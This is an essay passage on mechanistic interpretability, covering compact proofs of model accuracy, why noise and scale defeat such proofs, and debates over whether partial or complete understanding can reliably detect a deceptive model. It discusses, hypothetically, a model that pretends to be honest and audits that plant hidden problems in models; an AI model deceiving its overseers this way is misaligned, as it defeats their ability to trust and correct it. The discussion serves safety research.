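A proof here is a calculation on the model's weights, together with a theorem that the result can't exceed the true accuracy. Its length is the amount of computation it takes, and it is tighter the closer the guaranteed accuracy is to the true one. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. This is feasible when the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, because there are $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million. With ten numbers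 there would be about $10^{18}$ inputs, which is too many to run.

An explanation of the mechanism allows a shorter proof. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. For a given largest number, one can calculate from the weights how much attention the smaller numbers could draw away from it and how much they could raise the scores of wrong answers. If the right answer still has the highest score in the worst case, the model is correct on every input with that maximum, so one need not run each combination of smaller numbers.

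The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 models trained from different random seeds. They found that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Shortening a proof is a more demanding standard than effect explained. The claim that everything a head does matters scores 100% on effect explained, but it doesn't shorten a proof because it gives no reason to skip any case.

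Noise in the weights limits the method. An explanation describes the main pattern in a matrix, and the rest looks like small, unstructured errors. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they usually add up to about 0.1. A proof can't rely on the signs being random, so it has to allow for a total of 1.0 unless it includes a calculation of the exact total, which makes it longer. The problem gets worse as errors pass through several matrices. Gross and colleagues identify these accumulating errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs, and a language model has many more matrices than the one-layer transformers they studied.

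There are also far more cases. GPT-2 Small can read 1,024 tokens at once, which allows about $10^{4814}$ inputs of that length. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a proof about all inputs would mostly cover text that will never occur. A proof about ordinary English text would need a formal definition of such text, which nobody can write down precisely.

A bound on accuracy does not automatically rule out rare failures. If the four-number model is proven to be at least 99.9% accurate, it could still give almost 17,000 wrong answers. To rule out a dangerous behaviour, researchers would need to prove that no input produces it, which requires a formal definition of the behaviour and an explanation with no gaps where it could occur.

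### Partial and complete understanding

Showing that a model lacks a feature is much harder than showing that it has one. If a researcher finds a feature for deceiving the user and shows that the model uses it, the finding holds even if the rest of the model is unexplained. Ruling out such a feature requires explaining nearly all of the model. An explanation that covers 99% of a model therefore might not be enough to show that it is safe, even though one that covers 10% could provide decisive evidence of danger.

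Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now concentrates on uses that don't need full coverage (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, tries simple methods before complicated ones, and measures progress on tasks with a clear outcome. Several of its members knew the ambitious approach well from working on the detailed explanation of head 10.7.

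Neel Nanda, who leads the team, made a related argument earlier that year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doubted that interpretability would ever give highly reliable assurance that a model isn't deceptive, because researchers can't show they haven't missed something. He had the same doubt about methods based only on behaviour, and concluded that developers should use interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

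A complete explanation of a small model also might not help explain a large one. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), one participant thought it might be possible to completely understand a one-layer model trained on simple stories, but expected the result to be a collection of heuristics and wondered what it would reveal about GPT-4. An explanation describes only one set of weights. Olah expects most properties to change gradually as models grow, but notes that induction heads can form quite suddenly during training. Developers who relied on a complete explanation would have to check it again whenever they trained the model further.

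Those who still want full understanding have several answers. Lucius Bushnaq, who later helped to develop parameter decomposition, conceded in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius Discuss Interpretability* that interpretability then had essentially no practical use, but he considered this normal for a new science and compared it with the early days of quantum mechanics. He also doubted that looking for outward signs of deception would work on future models without a theory that makes strong predictions. If he is right, tests of immediate usefulness will favour methods that work on current models and fail on later ones.

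Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), shortly after DeepMind's announcement. He argued that mechanisms matter most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He also pointed to the field's real progress towards simple and faithful circuits, including his team's work on weight-sparse models, but those circuits still start from hand-written tasks.

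Others, such as Olah, see value in explanations that are nearly right. He regards most circuit research as case studies that build skills for when researchers have solved superposition. He also thinks a component with one dominant role and some minor ones is good enough for many purposes, because the other circuits it takes part in will interfere only mildly. That is a reasonable defence of an 80% score if the remaining 20% consists of many small effects, but the score would be the same if a single unrelated role made up the 20%.

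In the most recent statements from 2026, researchers are more cautious about what the ambitious approach has achieved, but they have not given it up. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest units that a fuller explanation might use, as do Turner and colleagues, but neither group claims to have explained even a small model completely. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research programmes with different goals. They warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and list false confidence among the risks of interpretability.

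That warning applies to both camps. A pragmatic researcher may be too reassured when a partial tool finds no sign of deception, and an ambitious one may be too reassured by a high coverage score. The pragmatic researcher can measure how often this happens by hiding known problems in models and counting how many the tool detects. Ambitious researchers could test their explanations the same way. Regularly finding the planted behaviours would be better evidence of understanding than the coverage score, and an explanation that regularly missed them would offer little reassurance even if it covered 95% of a model's effect.
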